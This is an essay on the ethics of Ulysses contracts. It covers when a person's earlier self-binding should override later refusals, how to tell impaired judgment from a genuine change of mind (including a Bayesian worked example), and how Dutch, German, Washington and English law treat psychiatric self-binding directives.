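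Not every apparent protest is a change of mind, however. *New VSED Advance Directive* concerns people who direct in advance that carers withhold food and drink by mouth in late dementia. It argues that a patient who later shows that she wants to eat hasn't revoked her directive, because she would have to understand what she was revoking. Nor has she changed her mind in the usual sense, since she has formed no new view about surviving into advanced dementia. This argument doesn't settle whether it is right to withhold food from someone who wants it. It also doesn't dispose of P's refusal so easily, because he may know exactly what he signed and say that he is revoking it.

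John Davis, in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses Is Competent to Refuse* (2008), defends enforcement even against a patient who can competently refuse. Davis argues that clinicians respect someone's autonomy by letting him shape his circumstances over time, because he will live with the results, as well as by doing what he wants at the moment. The argument fits the start of an episode, when P may still be competent but he and his doctor both know what is likely to come next. It fits Leah less well, because her request to Sam is itself an attempt to shape the rest of her life, whereas P's refusal would wreck plans he will still have in the summer.

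### Is the later self someone else?

A different objection is that the earlier self has no right to bind the later one because they are not the same person. Parfit denies that personal identity is a deep fact beyond psychological links such as memory, intention and character. These links can be strong or weak, so he thinks it is sometimes natural to speak of a person's successive selves.

Parfit uses this idea to explain why the nobleman's wife might feel bound by her promise. She made it to the young man she married. If his ideals were essential to him, the middle-aged man who asks for release is only a later self, and he can't release her any more than a stranger could. Her promise would be like one made to a man, now dead, to look after his children.

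In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that the same reasoning defeats the original arrangement. Parfit also holds that a person's promise can bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too in twenty years, so perhaps she never made the promise. She may also be a widow, since her marriage vows last only until her husband's death, and the document requires a wife's consent. If the links between the young and the middle-aged man are weak rather than absent, the older man should keep at least some power to release her.

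Beck's objection seems right, because the wife inconsistently treats the young man and the older man as one person when he signs and as two when he objects. If they are two people, the young man has no authority to dispose of the older man's property, and if they are one, he has the ordinary right to change his mind.

Calling P "a different person" when he is manic, as his family do, also doesn't explain why his earlier decision may overrule his later one. He remembers his episodes and lives with what he did in them. If the manic P really were someone else, stopping him would protect an innocent third party, and P's consent would be unnecessary.

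### Gratitude afterwards

Defenders of binding often point out that the person bound is grateful afterwards. Ulysses presumably thanked his crew, and Captain Ahab shows no sign of resenting the seamen who held him down for the hot iron. Schelling first thought that his own gratitude in Ahab's place would settle the matter, but then questioned what it would prove, since the man who thanks the sailors is no longer the one facing the iron. If a doctor hurt somebody else to save Schelling's life, Schelling's thanks wouldn't show that the doctor had acted rightly.

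Schelling tests whether a person's later thanks can justify holding him to an earlier decision. He supposes that he has thanked the people who burned his infected leg, then learns that his other leg is infected, and he asks whether he would withdraw his thanks so that they don't think he wants it done again. He also asks how many later selves must endorse a decision before their endorsement counts. Later thanks can't justify holding a patient to an earlier request to die, because he won't be alive to thank his doctors or complain.

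Another worry is that the binding itself may produce the gratitude. Suppose a family forcibly removes a young woman from a religious group and pressures her until she gives up her new beliefs. She may well thank them. If they had left her alone, she might have thanked the group for keeping her. An observer could tell from her gratitude which side had succeeded in changing her, but not which side had been right to try.

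One way to test whether enforcing the contract created the person's wish for early treatment is to ask how he would feel if nobody had bound him. P wants early treatment after episodes in which he didn't get it, so enforcement can't have created his wish, although a sceptic could say that the compulsory treatment he eventually received influenced him. If he were also glad after early treatment, he would favour it whether or not he had received it. How often patients feel this way is an empirical question.

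The nobleman could easily fail the test. If his wife refuses, he may grow proud of having given away his land. If she consents, he may enjoy his estate and be thankful that she was sensible. Leah might likewise come to approve of whatever Sam does. In such cases, the person's later approval partly depends on what the binder decided, so the binder can't use it as a guide.

P agrees with his earlier decision only when he is well. He will probably object again in the next episode, and giving that objection less weight requires another argument. His gratitude can be good evidence of what he values, but it doesn't give the earlier decision its authority.

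### When nothing is wrong with the later judgment

Most of the case for overruling P depends on a fault in his later judgment or on his losing touch with something he values. If Leah converts after careful thought, neither is present, and both precedent autonomy and Franklin-Hall's account favour letting her stop the payments. Authenticity and gratitude could support either her earlier decision or her later one.

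Leah's forecast is also slightly odd. Franklin-Hall notes that someone who expects to judge a value better later should try to adopt it now, and that she should disregard a future judgment she expects to be worse. If Leah trusts the reasoning that will lead her to the Church, she should already be taking its conclusion seriously. If she distrusts it, she should explain to Sam what will go wrong. If she replies that values can't be right or wrong and that she simply prefers her present ones, her later self could say the same, and Sam would have no reason to side with her earlier self.

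The nobleman has a better answer, because he can say that wealth will change his mind without giving him any new reason to change it. Many people have seen wealth do this to someone. His wife would then have to decide whether he sincerely believes his later arguments or makes them because he is comfortable, and she would probably rely on her own opinion of socialism.

Defenders can also appeal to the freedom to commit oneself. Schelling observes that full freedom includes the freedom to restrict one's later choices, because otherwise a person couldn't make reliable promises to others. *The ethics of anti-love drugs*, which discusses drugs that would weaken a love the person thinks she shouldn't act on, concludes that there is no decisive objection to precommitment in general. If nobody could bind herself against a change of values, some lifelong projects could not be guaranteed. That would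 be a real loss, but it doesn't show that the earlier self should prevail. Dworkin's idea of integrity, or living by one's convictions, doesn't show this either. Franklin-Hall points out that if consistency with a person's past were enough, it would justify overriding many competent people who decide to live differently.

Sometimes a person can act on her present values without asking anyone to refuse her later. Leah could give all her savings to the campaign today. She might later regret it as a Catholic, but people often regret gifts, and Sam would never have to refuse a request from her. The nobleman can't do this because he hasn't inherited the land yet.

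But he could promise the land to the peasants, and then only they could release him. If they accepted the promise and made plans that depended on it, they would have a claim of their own. His wife could then refuse her consent to protect that claim. His loss of faith in socialism would not cancel the claim, just as it would not cancel a debt.

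## Telling impaired judgment from a justified change of mind

When someone asks to be released from a Ulysses contract, the reason is rarely clear from the request alone. A manic patient may ask to stop his medication because he can't see that he is ill. Another patient may ask because a blood test has shown that the drug is damaging his kidneys. Both are sincere and will say they have thought about it.

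In *Ulysses Unbound* (March 2026), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He adapted the essay from a lecture he gave at the University of Oxford in November 2025. In the university's notice for the lecture, *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, he calls knowing when to trust reason and when to trust passion a huge challenge.

Ulysses's crew had an unusually easy version of the problem. After Circe's warning, they could assume that he was impaired near the Sirens' island, whatever he signalled. This was still risky, because if he had seen a rock ahead and tried to warn them, they would have tied him tighter.

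### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, called reflection, for how a person's present opinions should relate to the ones she expects to hold later. It requires that

P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r

Here P is her confidence now, Pₜ is her confidence at a later time t, and A is any claim. Supposing that she will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should be 80% confident of it now, in effect treating her later self as an expert.

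The idea is plausible for someone who expects to learn more. In van Fraassen (1995), *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, a weather forecaster announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain, and he will update the figure at 8 a.m. If his training manual would bring it below 20% whatever data arrive overnight, the evening forecast is defective and he should lower it at once. Van Fraassen's more general version requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. She can expect to make mistakes, as long as she doesn't expect them all to fall on the same side of her present view.

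Ulysses believes that steering for the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe during the song that it would bring peace and happiness. If the reflection principle applied to him, he would have to accept the later opinion now and would have no reason to ask for the ropes. So anyone who binds herself because she expects to misjudge the facts needs an exception to the principle, or a reason why it doesn't apply.

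Van Fraassen defends the principle with two reasons of the second kind. The first is that the principle applies only to a person's own opinions. Someone in a coma has none, and someone who repeats what a torturer dictates or a hypnotist has planted isn't expressing her own. The second concerns people who can still think for themselves. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen argues that the scientist shouldn't simply predict that he will become a materialist. Now that he knows about the effect, he should commit to changing his mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency is too strong for that, his later behaviour will be a "sad parody" of forming opinions, and he is in the same position as the hypnotized person.

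This may save the principle, but it only restates the binder's problem, since he now has to find out whether the man at the mast has a real opinion or only an imitation of one. Van Fraassen admits that cases fall on a continuum. He describes a diner who talks confidently of driving home after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine, a rum tart and a brandy, and then asks about the same diner halfway through the meal. Tom might have to answer that question about Maria. Being forewarned also doesn't seem to help P, who still resists treatment when an episode starts.

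### Correcting for foreseen impairment

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) accepts that the principle fails in such cases. One counterexample, from the philosopher David Christensen, is an imaginary drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle would require someone who knows she is about to take LSQ to be 99% confident now that she can fly, even though taking the drug is no evidence that she can.

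Briggs keeps reflection for a person who is certain that she will receive true evidence and conditionalize on it. For everyone else, Briggs adds a correction:

P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is how much she expects r to exceed the confidence her evidence will then support. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the correction cancels the drug's entire effect and leaves her present opinion unchanged.

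A smaller correction is enough for Persi, a magician who has a 90% chance of knowing how a fair coin landed and otherwise guesses. He is so eloquent that anyone who hears his report becomes certain of it. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. So, supposing she will become certain of heads, his listener should now be 95% confident of it.

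In another version, Persi talks faster when he is guessing. His listener believes him either way, but should be only 50% confident in what he says when he talks fast and fully confident when he talks slowly. A bystander who isn't swayed by his eloquence could tell from his speed whether he is guessing. A binder can likewise use a sign of impairment, if there is one, that the impaired person overlooks.

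Briggs also argues that someone who violates reflection need not be incoherent. She may just be doubting herself, which is reasonable if she has grounds for it. Ulysses can therefore distrust his later opinion without contradicting himself.

Leah's case depends on how she sees her reading. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is 90% sure that she would come to believe in God if she studied at a university where all the professors think belief can be a matter of choice. The agnostic might expect the university to ruin her standards, teach her to notice evidence she now misses, or both. Reflection requires her to adopt the later opinion now only if she expects a pure improvement.

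*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) applies reflection to learning and other favourable changes, and a backward-looking principle to forgetting and other unfavourable ones. *Deference, respect and intensionality* argues that whether someone must defer to a person at a time can depend on how she picks out that person and time. P might reasonably trust "me next March" and distrust "me in the first week of an episode", even if his next episode turns out to begin in March. His clinician then has to work out which description fits.

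### Temptation and judgment

Pleas for release usually concern what to do as well as what to believe. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton treats a resolution as an intention meant to stand firm against desires the person expects to have. Philosophers have traditionally described weakness of will as acting against one's judgment of what is best. Holton notes that the desire can also change that judgment, and the person who gives in is then doing what she now thinks best.

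According to Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that temptation often causes inappropriate shifts of judgment, and that resolutions block them. For Holton, a resolution consists of an intention to do something and a second intention to keep to the first. Liberman objects that the second intention is just as vulnerable to temptation. A binder who doesn't feel the temptation is in a better position.

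If Holton is right, a person's sincerity is very little evidence that her change of mind is justified. A smoker who says that one cigarette won't hurt may have come to believe it because she wants one. Holton counts her as weak-willed if she unreasonably revises her resolution in response to the desires it was supposed to defeat. But if she gives it up because she now believes, even unreasonably, that it rested on a false premise, she is weak-willed only if that belief is a rationalization of the desire.

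Keeping a resolution can be a mistake. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. After a day he may be far thirstier than he expected, and it would be stubborn to go on. If he had bound himself on the assumption that every strong desire is a temptation, he would have to finish.

### A worked example

A binder usually can't observe what caused a change of mind, but he can ask how likely the same request would be from an impaired person and from a sound one. Suppose Daniel used to gamble heavily. He puts his savings in his sister Nora's name for a year and tells her to refuse if he asks for any of the money. Nora thinks there is a 30% chance that he will be gambling again by June. If he is, there is a 90% chance that he will ask for money that month, and if he isn't, there is a 10% chance. In June he asks. The probability that he is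 gambling is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

Daniel explains that his car has failed its inspection and he needs it for work. Nora calls the garage, which confirms this. If he were gambling, he would ask whether or not the car had broken down, so she thinks only 5% of his requests would come with a confirmed need like this one. If he weren't, she thinks 60% would. The probability that he is gambling falls to

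(0.27 × 0.05) / (0.27 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.6) = 0.0135 / 0.0555 ≈ 24%

The request multiplies by nine the odds that Daniel is gambling, and the garage's answer divides them by twelve. Nora has changed her mind twice without judging whether Daniel sounds convincing.

The result is sensitive to her estimates. If Daniel has spent weeks looking for a genuine expense to use as an excuse, the 5% might be 30%, and the probability would fall only to 66%. A request is also weaker evidence of impairment if people of sound judgment often make it. Ruth would ask her brother for her savings in every episode, but she would also ask in 70% of the cases in which she is well, because the restaurant would be a good investment in those cases. If her brother initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she is ill, her request should raise his estimate only to 38%.

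### Five practical tests

Few people who bind themselves have figures like Nora's, but they can look for the kinds of evidence that changed hers. Below, a false positive is a person of sound judgment whom a test marks as impaired, and a false negative is an impaired person whom it marks as sound.

The binder can start by asking whether the person foresaw the reason they now give. If Maria warned Tom that she would say "I feel fine", she has already told him to give it little weight. This test wrongly counts people as impaired when a reason they foresaw turns out to be much stronger than they expected, as with Holton's thirsty man. Many of the impaired people it misses have invented a new reason. Circe warned Ulysses about the song but not about the Sirens' offer of knowledge, so he could have given his crew a reason that nobody had predicted. The binder should therefore consider a new reason,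 but not release the person just because it is new.

Nora's call to the garage is an outside check, and it gave her better evidence than anything Daniel could have said. This test works badly for reasons that no one else can inspect. A patient may be right that a drug has dulled his feelings, and no one else can confirm Leah's conversion, so the test could wrongly class both as impaired. It can also miss impairment in people who give true but inadequate reasons. During an episode, Ruth might correctly report that the restaurant is full every night but leave out that it loses money on each meal. The binder therefore has to check both that the fact is true and that it supports the request.

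A third test is whether the wish persists. Many cravings pass within hours, and Ulysses would have stopped pleading once the song was out of hearing. But mania can last for weeks, so a manic patient can pass a three-day test. Someone whose judgment is sound can also fail it, because she has to act before the three days are up or gives up asking after two refusals. The wait is useful only if it lasts longer than the impairment and ends while there is still time to act.

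The binder should also consider whether repeated requests rest on one lasting reason or a new excuse each time. Suppose each request Daniel makes while gambling has an independent 5% chance of coming with an excuse that checks out. After 14 requests, there is about a 51% chance that at least one excuse has checked out. If Nora judged the fourteenth request as though it were the first, he could get the money by asking often enough. But if he has needed the same car repair for two weeks, asking repeatedly doesn't count against him.

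Comparing a person's state with a description she gave in advance avoids arguing about her reasons. People who know P can look for the early signs he listed, such as fast speech and irritability, whatever he says about treatment. Clinicians also assess decision-making capacity, which is a separate question. P would be a false positive if he were talking fast about a concert, or irritable because his family kept watching him for symptoms. He would be a false negative if an episode took an unfamiliar form, or if he had learned to hide the signs. Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but they may share an innocent cause, such as a sleepless night that leaves P both irritable and talkative.

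Finally, the binder can ask who gains from release. If the restaurant owner drafted Ruth's request, her brother has reason to be suspicious. The same test applies to governments. The abstract of Pelc's lecture, on the University of Oxford website, mentions leaders who print money before an election or impose tariffs to please domestic lobbies. If a government asked just before an election to suspend a limit on printing money, the request would deserve suspicion, but that suspicion would be a false positive if the banks really were about to fail.

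Motive is weak evidence on its own, because most people who ask for something expect to gain from it. Checking for a motive also misses some cases of impairment, since a manic person may want to give away his furniture to strangers who never asked for it. The person enforcing the contract should also consider his own interests. Tom, for example, might be slower to believe that Maria is sober if he hoped to borrow her car.

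These tests overlap, so a binder can't treat five favourable answers as five independent pieces of evidence. If Daniel invented an expense and a friend agreed to confirm it, the expense could look new, checkable and persistent. Nora would learn more by calling a garage she chose herself than by getting another statement from the friend.

### How sure the binder needs to be

A 24% chance of impairment doesn't by itself tell Nora what to do. Let p be the probability that Daniel is gambling, L the harm from giving him the money if he is, and K the harm from refusing if he isn't. Releasing him has the lower expected cost if pL is less than (1 − p)K, which is the same as

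p < K / (K + L)

The person enforcing a Ulysses contract can make two mistakes. She can release the signer when his judgment is impaired, or hold him to the contract when his judgment is sound. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should release him whenever his judgment is more likely to be sound than not. The worse a wrong release would be compared with wrongly holding him, the stronger the evidence she needs that his judgment is sound.

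| Harm of a wrong release, compared with a wrong refusal | Release if the chance of impairment is below | After the request alone (79%) | After the garage confirms (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as great | 83% | Release | Release |
| Equal | 50% | Refuse | Release |
| Twice as great | 33% | Refuse | Release |
| Four times as great | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1,000 times as great | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |

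Maria's case belongs near the bottom of the table. If Tom wrongly keeps her keys, she pays for a taxi, but if he wrongly returns them, someone could die. He would need to be almost certain that she was sober, so a flat refusal makes sense even though it will sometimes be wrong. P's case is harder because both errors are serious. A wrong refusal means compulsory treatment for someone who had good reason to decline it, and after a wrong release he could again lose everything in his flat. Better evidence matters more here than in Maria's case, where hardly anything she said could change the answer.

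The harm of a wrong release has to be an average, because an impaired person sometimes asks for the right thing. When Ruth invests blindly, she loses $2,000 on average. When she is well and asks for the money, a refusal costs her $10,000. Her brother should therefore refuse only if the chance that she is ill exceeds 10/12, or 83%. After her request that chance is 38%, so he should hand over the money. The 83% threshold corresponds to the earlier one of 78%, which applied before she had asked. If the possible loss is $100,000, blind investing loses $23,000 on average. The threshold then drops to 10/33, or about 30%, which is below 38%, so he should refuse.

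Ruth's brother could avoid most of the difficulty of judging whether she is ill by reading the restaurant's accounts. If they are good, it hardly matters whether she is ill. The person enforcing the contract may not need to diagnose the person bound by it if he can judge the request on its merits, though this brings back some paternalism. Sam can't use this method with Leah, because he can't learn from her financial records whether she should have become a Catholic.

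The harms that matter are the ones the bound person would count, and that person can tell the binder beforehand which mistake they fear more. Otherwise the binder may give too much weight to the mistake people will blame them for. If Daniel gambles the money away, the whole family will know Nora gave it to him, but if she wrongly refuses and he loses his job, she can say she only did what he asked.

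## How psychiatric self-binding directives are written, triggered and revoked

A psychiatric advance directive is a document that records a person's wishes for mental health care in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, the person also asks to be admitted and treated even if they refuse at the time. P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, fears being admitted too late more than being admitted too early. Gergel and Owen quote his request to his clinicians, made when he is well, to put him in hospital at the start of an episode "even if I seem to still have some control".

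The first Dutch law on self-binding directives, the *Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen* (2006), appeared in the Staatsblad, the official gazette, and took effect in 2008. A new law replaced it in 2020, but the original is a good guide to how a directive works because it covers every step from drafting to discharge in a few pages.

### Drafting while well

Under the 2006 law, a patient aged 16 or over wrote the directive with a psychiatrist from the hospital where she wanted treatment, and could ask a patients' advocate for help. A second psychiatrist, who had recently examined her but had no part in her treatment, had to certify that she understood the document and its consequences, and that the planned treatment could restore her ability to weigh her own interests.

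The first certificate concerns decision-making capacity, which *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) defines as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's fundamental values and preferences. P could probably prove he has it easily, because people with bipolar disorder can recover capacity fully between episodes and he has been through compulsory treatment often enough to know what he is asking for.

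It is harder to show that the patient signs freely. A patient who knows that his doctors can commit him anyway may agree to whatever they suggest, and relatives may want him in hospital for their own peace of mind. Gergel and Owen accept some of this risk. They want a clinician to help draft the directive, because clinicians know the patient's history and which treatments are realistic, but they think the idea should come mainly from the patient. They are wary of giving relatives a formal role, since a relative may pressure the patient and may later become a target of his anger when he is manic.

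Scholten and colleagues suggest including a trusted person, such as a relative, or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker. The peer support worker seems safer, because he gains nothing from the patient's admission and has no family tie with the patient to damage.

### Warning signs, treatments and time limits

The directive lists the signs that an episode is starting. P's list includes fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", grandiosity, going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Gergel and Owen also describe a Dutch directive that authorized six weeks of compulsory treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed at least two of eight signs, which included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner, buying presents, neglecting her hygiene and a "basic rejecting attitude".

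The patient then says what treatment she wants. Kay Jamison, an American professor of psychiatry who has bipolar disorder and once survived an overdose of lithium, has an agreement asking for hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy if she becomes that ill again, even if she is unwilling. A directive can also name second-choice treatments, people to contact and someone to manage the patient's affairs. Under the 2006 Dutch law, a hospital that admitted a patient on the basis of her directive could force on her only the treatment it described, so she could refuse a drug by leaving it out.

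Scholten and colleagues report that professionals, mostly in Germany, worried that precise instructions could restrict them in situations nobody had foreseen. But vague instructions leave people arguing about what the patient meant.

The 2006 law limited treatment under a directive to six weeks, and the directive expired after a year unless the patient renewed it. The present Dutch law leaves the maximum duration of treatment to the directive, which must also state when compulsory treatment should stop. P's request could lead to a much longer period, because it names Section 3 of England's Mental Health Act 1983. That section allows up to six months at first, although his clinician or a tribunal can discharge him sooner.

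### From the first signs to discharge

When the signs appeared and the patient refused help, her psychiatrist or a person she had named in advance could apply to the public prosecutor. An outside psychiatrist first had to examine her and confirm that the circumstances described in the directive had arisen. Unless the application was clearly unfounded, the prosecutor took it to a judge, who had five days to decide.

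The judge had to find only that those circumstances were present and that the patient was unwilling, not that the patient was dangerous. Dutch service-user organizations had pressed for this because reforms in 1994 had restricted commitment to cases of immediate risk, and some patients wanted to be able to get treatment sooner.

The hospital had to discharge her when the authorized period ran out, or earlier if she regained the ability to weigh her interests in treatment. An inspector then checked whether the hospital had followed the directive.

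### The trigger dilemma

Ordinary commitment laws generally make doctors wait for a risk of serious harm to health or safety. In a Ruhr University Bochum announcement (2023), Matthé Scholten points out that "social and financial damage often occurs already at an earlier stage". P loses his possessions while his doctors still consider him below the threshold for compulsory treatment.

Clinicians who act on the first signs of mania may save the man's possessions, but they may also force treatment on him while he can still decide for himself. Waiting until he has clearly lost capacity avoids that wrong but gives up much of the benefit he wanted from the directive. Mania usually builds gradually, so even a careful observer may be unable to tell on which day he lost capacity.

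The case of the woman with eight signs shows how easily an early trigger can be met while the person is well. Plenty of healthy people buy presents and invite guests to dinner in the same week. If each of her signs appears in 5% of her healthy weeks, independently of the others, at least two will appear together in about 5.7% of those weeks, or roughly three times a year. Requiring three signs would cut the false alarms to about one every three years. In a real episode, however, her doctors would have to wait for the third sign, and by then she might have spent her savings.

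Gergel and Owen criticize the Dutch model because it seems to authorize treatment on the basis of behaviour alone, without anyone finding that the patient lacks capacity. The 2006 law did provide a partial safeguard by requiring the hospital to discharge any patient who could weigh her interests. The hospital should therefore have sent a capable woman home as soon as it recognized the mistake. But she would already have been through a compulsory admission, and her release would have depended on the hospital's medical director recognizing the mistake.

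### A capacity assessment based on the person's own pattern

Gergel and Owen propose that the warning signs trigger an assessment instead of an admission. When P's signs appear, his team offers him the treatment named in the directive. If he refuses, they immediately assess his capacity to decide about treatment, and the assessors must take into account what he wrote about his episodes. If he has capacity, he can refuse the treatment. If they find that he lacks it, they admit and treat him as the directive says, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees the treatment as usual and also checks that the clinicians are respecting the directive.

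The directive matters because a manic person can do well in an ordinary interview. Suppose P calmly explains that he is sleeping less because he has taken up philosophy, and that he has booked a trip to see some friends. This is all reasonable, but an assessor who has read the directive would know that P's previous episodes began the same way, and could ask him why he thinks this time is different. If he can't apply that history to his current situation, that is evidence that he lacks capacity.

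In the example with eight signs, the woman's three false alarms a year would lead to three assessments instead of three admissions. If the assessors wrongly found her incapable one time in ten, she would face about one wrongful admission every three years. That matches the rate under the three-sign rule, without the wait for a third sign.

The one-in-ten figure may be too generous, though, because the assessors will have read the patient's own statement that these signs mean she is losing capacity. If they simply accept this, they will find her incapable every time, and the assessment will add nothing. For it to be useful, they have to look for something beyond the signs, such as whether she understands why she was worried when she wrote the directive.

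Assessors could also mistake a real change in a person's values for illness. Gergel and Owen want them to notice when his present values don't fit the ones he has held over time. But he could take up religion in earnest, and a directive that lists "bible-bashing" as a sign of illness would count this against him. He would need a chance to explain himself, and it would help if he updated the directive while he was well.

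Gergel and Owen answer doubts about whether capacity assessments are objective by citing research on psychiatric inpatients, which found that different assessors using a structured method agreed very well about who had capacity. One study they cite found impaired capacity in 97% of people admitted with mania. These findings are reassuring about patients on a ward, most of whom are already very ill, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who is still at home on the second day of an episode. Scholten and colleagues list the difficulty of judging capacity when early warning signs appear as one of the main challenges.

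The method also takes time that many services don't have. Somebody has to go through the patient's history with him while he is well, when doctors usually see little of him. Ideally, the people who assess him later should also know him.

Some writers would say that the proposal gives up the essential feature of a Ulysses contract. Gergel and Owen quote Gallagher, who thinks the patient must be unable to revoke the directive even while technically competent. Gergel and Owen answer that nobody should override a person who can make the decision for himself. So if P passes the assessment on the first day, he can still go home and lose his furniture. Their proposal would get him assessed much earlier, which might be most of what he needs, but it can't guarantee what he asked for.

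### Revoking a directive or setting it aside

Under Gergel and Owen's model, a patient may revoke or change his directive at any time, provided he has capacity. If he revokes it on Monday and shows the first signs of illness on Wednesday, his clinicians have to work out whether he was already unwell on Monday.

The 2006 Dutch law avoided this by requiring a check when a patient withdrew her directive. She could revoke it if the psychiatrist who had written it with her agreed. Otherwise she needed an outside psychiatrist to certify her capacity, as she had when she signed. A well patient who had fallen out with her psychiatrist could therefore have had some trouble revoking it, although she could also let it lapse at the end of the year.

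German law has no formal requirements for revoking an advance directive. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) defends this because German directives can refuse treatment even at great risk to the patient. If she revokes such a refusal too easily, she will probably be treated. If a self-binding directive were as easy to revoke, a few angry words in the first week of an episode would cancel the treatment she had arranged.

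Clinicians can also defeat a directive by ignoring it. The 2006 law let the patient, or the person she had named, complain to the hospital's board if the hospital failed to give the treatment described in the directive. Gergel and Owen want similar accountability, because otherwise the patient could not be sure that anyone would act on the directive.

A right to complain doesn't guarantee a hospital bed. Scholten and colleagues note that admitting someone early under a directive may displace a patient in greater need. If only one bed is free, and P is in the first days of an episode while another patient is suicidal, a doctor can hardly be expected to give it to P, though P might reasonably feel let down.

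The rules for overriding refusals vary more widely. In Switzerland, once a patient is involuntarily committed, clinicians must consider a psychiatric directive but can override it. In Germany, they must follow a refusal even then, unless they have good reason to doubt that the directive is valid or applies to the situation. A patient who endangers others can still be confined, but not treated against his directive. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that German law offers little guidance on what to do with someone who has refused the treatment that would allow his release.

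In the American case *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a woman whose directive refused all psychiatric treatment successfully challenged the state laws used to try to overturn it. Gergel and Owen mention that cases like hers make clinicians anxious about directives in general. A self-binding directive should worry them less in this respect, because it asks for treatment.

### The law in four places

Only a few legal systems let a patient authorize treatment against her own later refusal.

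| Place | What a patient can put in writing | If she refuses treatment later |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A request for compulsory care, with her own trigger and time limit | A judge can authorize the care |
| Germany | Binding refusals, and consent to treatment | The ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment still apply |
| Washington State | Consent to treatment, with a waiver of the right to refuse it | The waiver can apply, depending on her capacity |
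| England and Wales | Wishes and decisions for clinicians to consider, once the new provision is in force | The ordinary criteria for detention still apply |

In the Netherlands, the main difficulty is delay. Under the 2020 law, the prosecutor appoints a medical director, who appoints an independent psychiatrist to examine the patient and a care manager to draft a plan. The medical director sends the papers back to the prosecutor, who petitions the judge. Nauta and Meynen note in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025) that critics have called the law a "bureaucratic monster". According to Scholten and colleagues, authorization based on a self-binding directive can take over four weeks. P wants treatment in the first days of an episode, so a wait that long would defeat his purpose. Directives were rare under the earlier law too. Gergel and Owen, drawing on Dutch research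 from 2012, say their use was extremely low and perhaps decreasing, and blame the time and complexity involved.

Dutch judges now also consider whether the patient's disorder creates a risk of harm, which the 2006 law did not require. Nauta and Meynen add that clinicians must respect a competent patient's wishes unless her life is in danger or she seriously endangers others. These rules protect competent patients better than the old test did, but they make it harder to act on the first signs of illness.

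A draft amendment on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website, would create a shorter procedure for self-binding directives. Once the prosecutor had petitioned the judge, the care manager could start temporary compulsory care without waiting for the ruling. The patient would still have to meet the general criteria, including serious harm resulting from her disorder. The draft would therefore do more to reduce the delay than to resolve the trigger dilemma. The accompanying *Memorie van toelichting* (explanatory memorandum) describes a capacity test as a snapshot and accepts that a patient whose capacity fluctuates sharply may still receive compulsory care.

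German law has made advance directives binding since 2009 and applies the same rules to mental and physical illness. A patient can use one to refuse a drug or to consent to treatment in advance, but not to set their own threshold for when they can be treated against their will. If they resist, doctors must show that the patient meets the ordinary legal criteria for involuntary treatment, even if the directive clearly asked them to act sooner.

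Since 2003, Washington has allowed patients to consent to treatment in advance and waive the right to refuse it. In 2015 Gergel and Owen knew of no other North American state with such a provision and found very little written about how it worked. They thought the law's definition of capacity was poorly suited to mania because it focused on cognitive abilities, which a manic person may keep. Legal opinion was divided, and one critical article in the *Washington Law Review* called the arrangement "Dr. Jekyll's waiver of Mr. Hyde's right to refuse medical treatment". Washington and Pennsylvania also let patients list their own signs of lost capacity, much as P wants to.

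England and Wales already had three kinds of advance decision, none of which gives P what he wants. He can refuse treatment in advance, but he wants to request it. He can also write down his wishes, which bind no one, or appoint someone to make health decisions for him, though mental health law prevails when treatment involves coercion. Scholten and colleagues describe a proposal for working within these limits. P would ask in advance for an assessment under the Mental Health Act as soon as his signs appeared, and the two doctors and specialist social worker who decide on admission would take his document into account.

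The *Mental Health Act 2025* adds the advance choice document, a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission and treatment, for use if she later lacks capacity. The Act requires health bodies to make information and help available, and to consider the particular benefits of writing the document within a year of leaving hospital. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), clinicians will have to consider these documents, but patients will have no statutory right to one.

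This part of the Act is not yet in force. The Act became law on 18 December 2025. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists only a few other sections as having started in February 2026 and gives no timetable for the rest. NHS Providers expects the first phase of significant reforms in 2028.

P could use the new document to describe his warning signs and ask for early admission, but it would not authorize anyone to admit him, so it does not by itself support self-binding. The Act's revised detention criteria might even work against him. The Royal College of Psychiatrists explains that they will require clear evidence of a risk of serious harm before anyone can be detained, and P already loses a great deal before doctors think the risk is serious enough.

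### The disability-rights objection

The committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to all involuntary treatment. According to Gergel and Owen, the committee's 2014 interpretation rejects both coercion and judgments that a person lacks capacity, and their own proposal depends on both. On the committee's view, P's advance consent would not make it acceptable to hold him in hospital while he was asking to leave.

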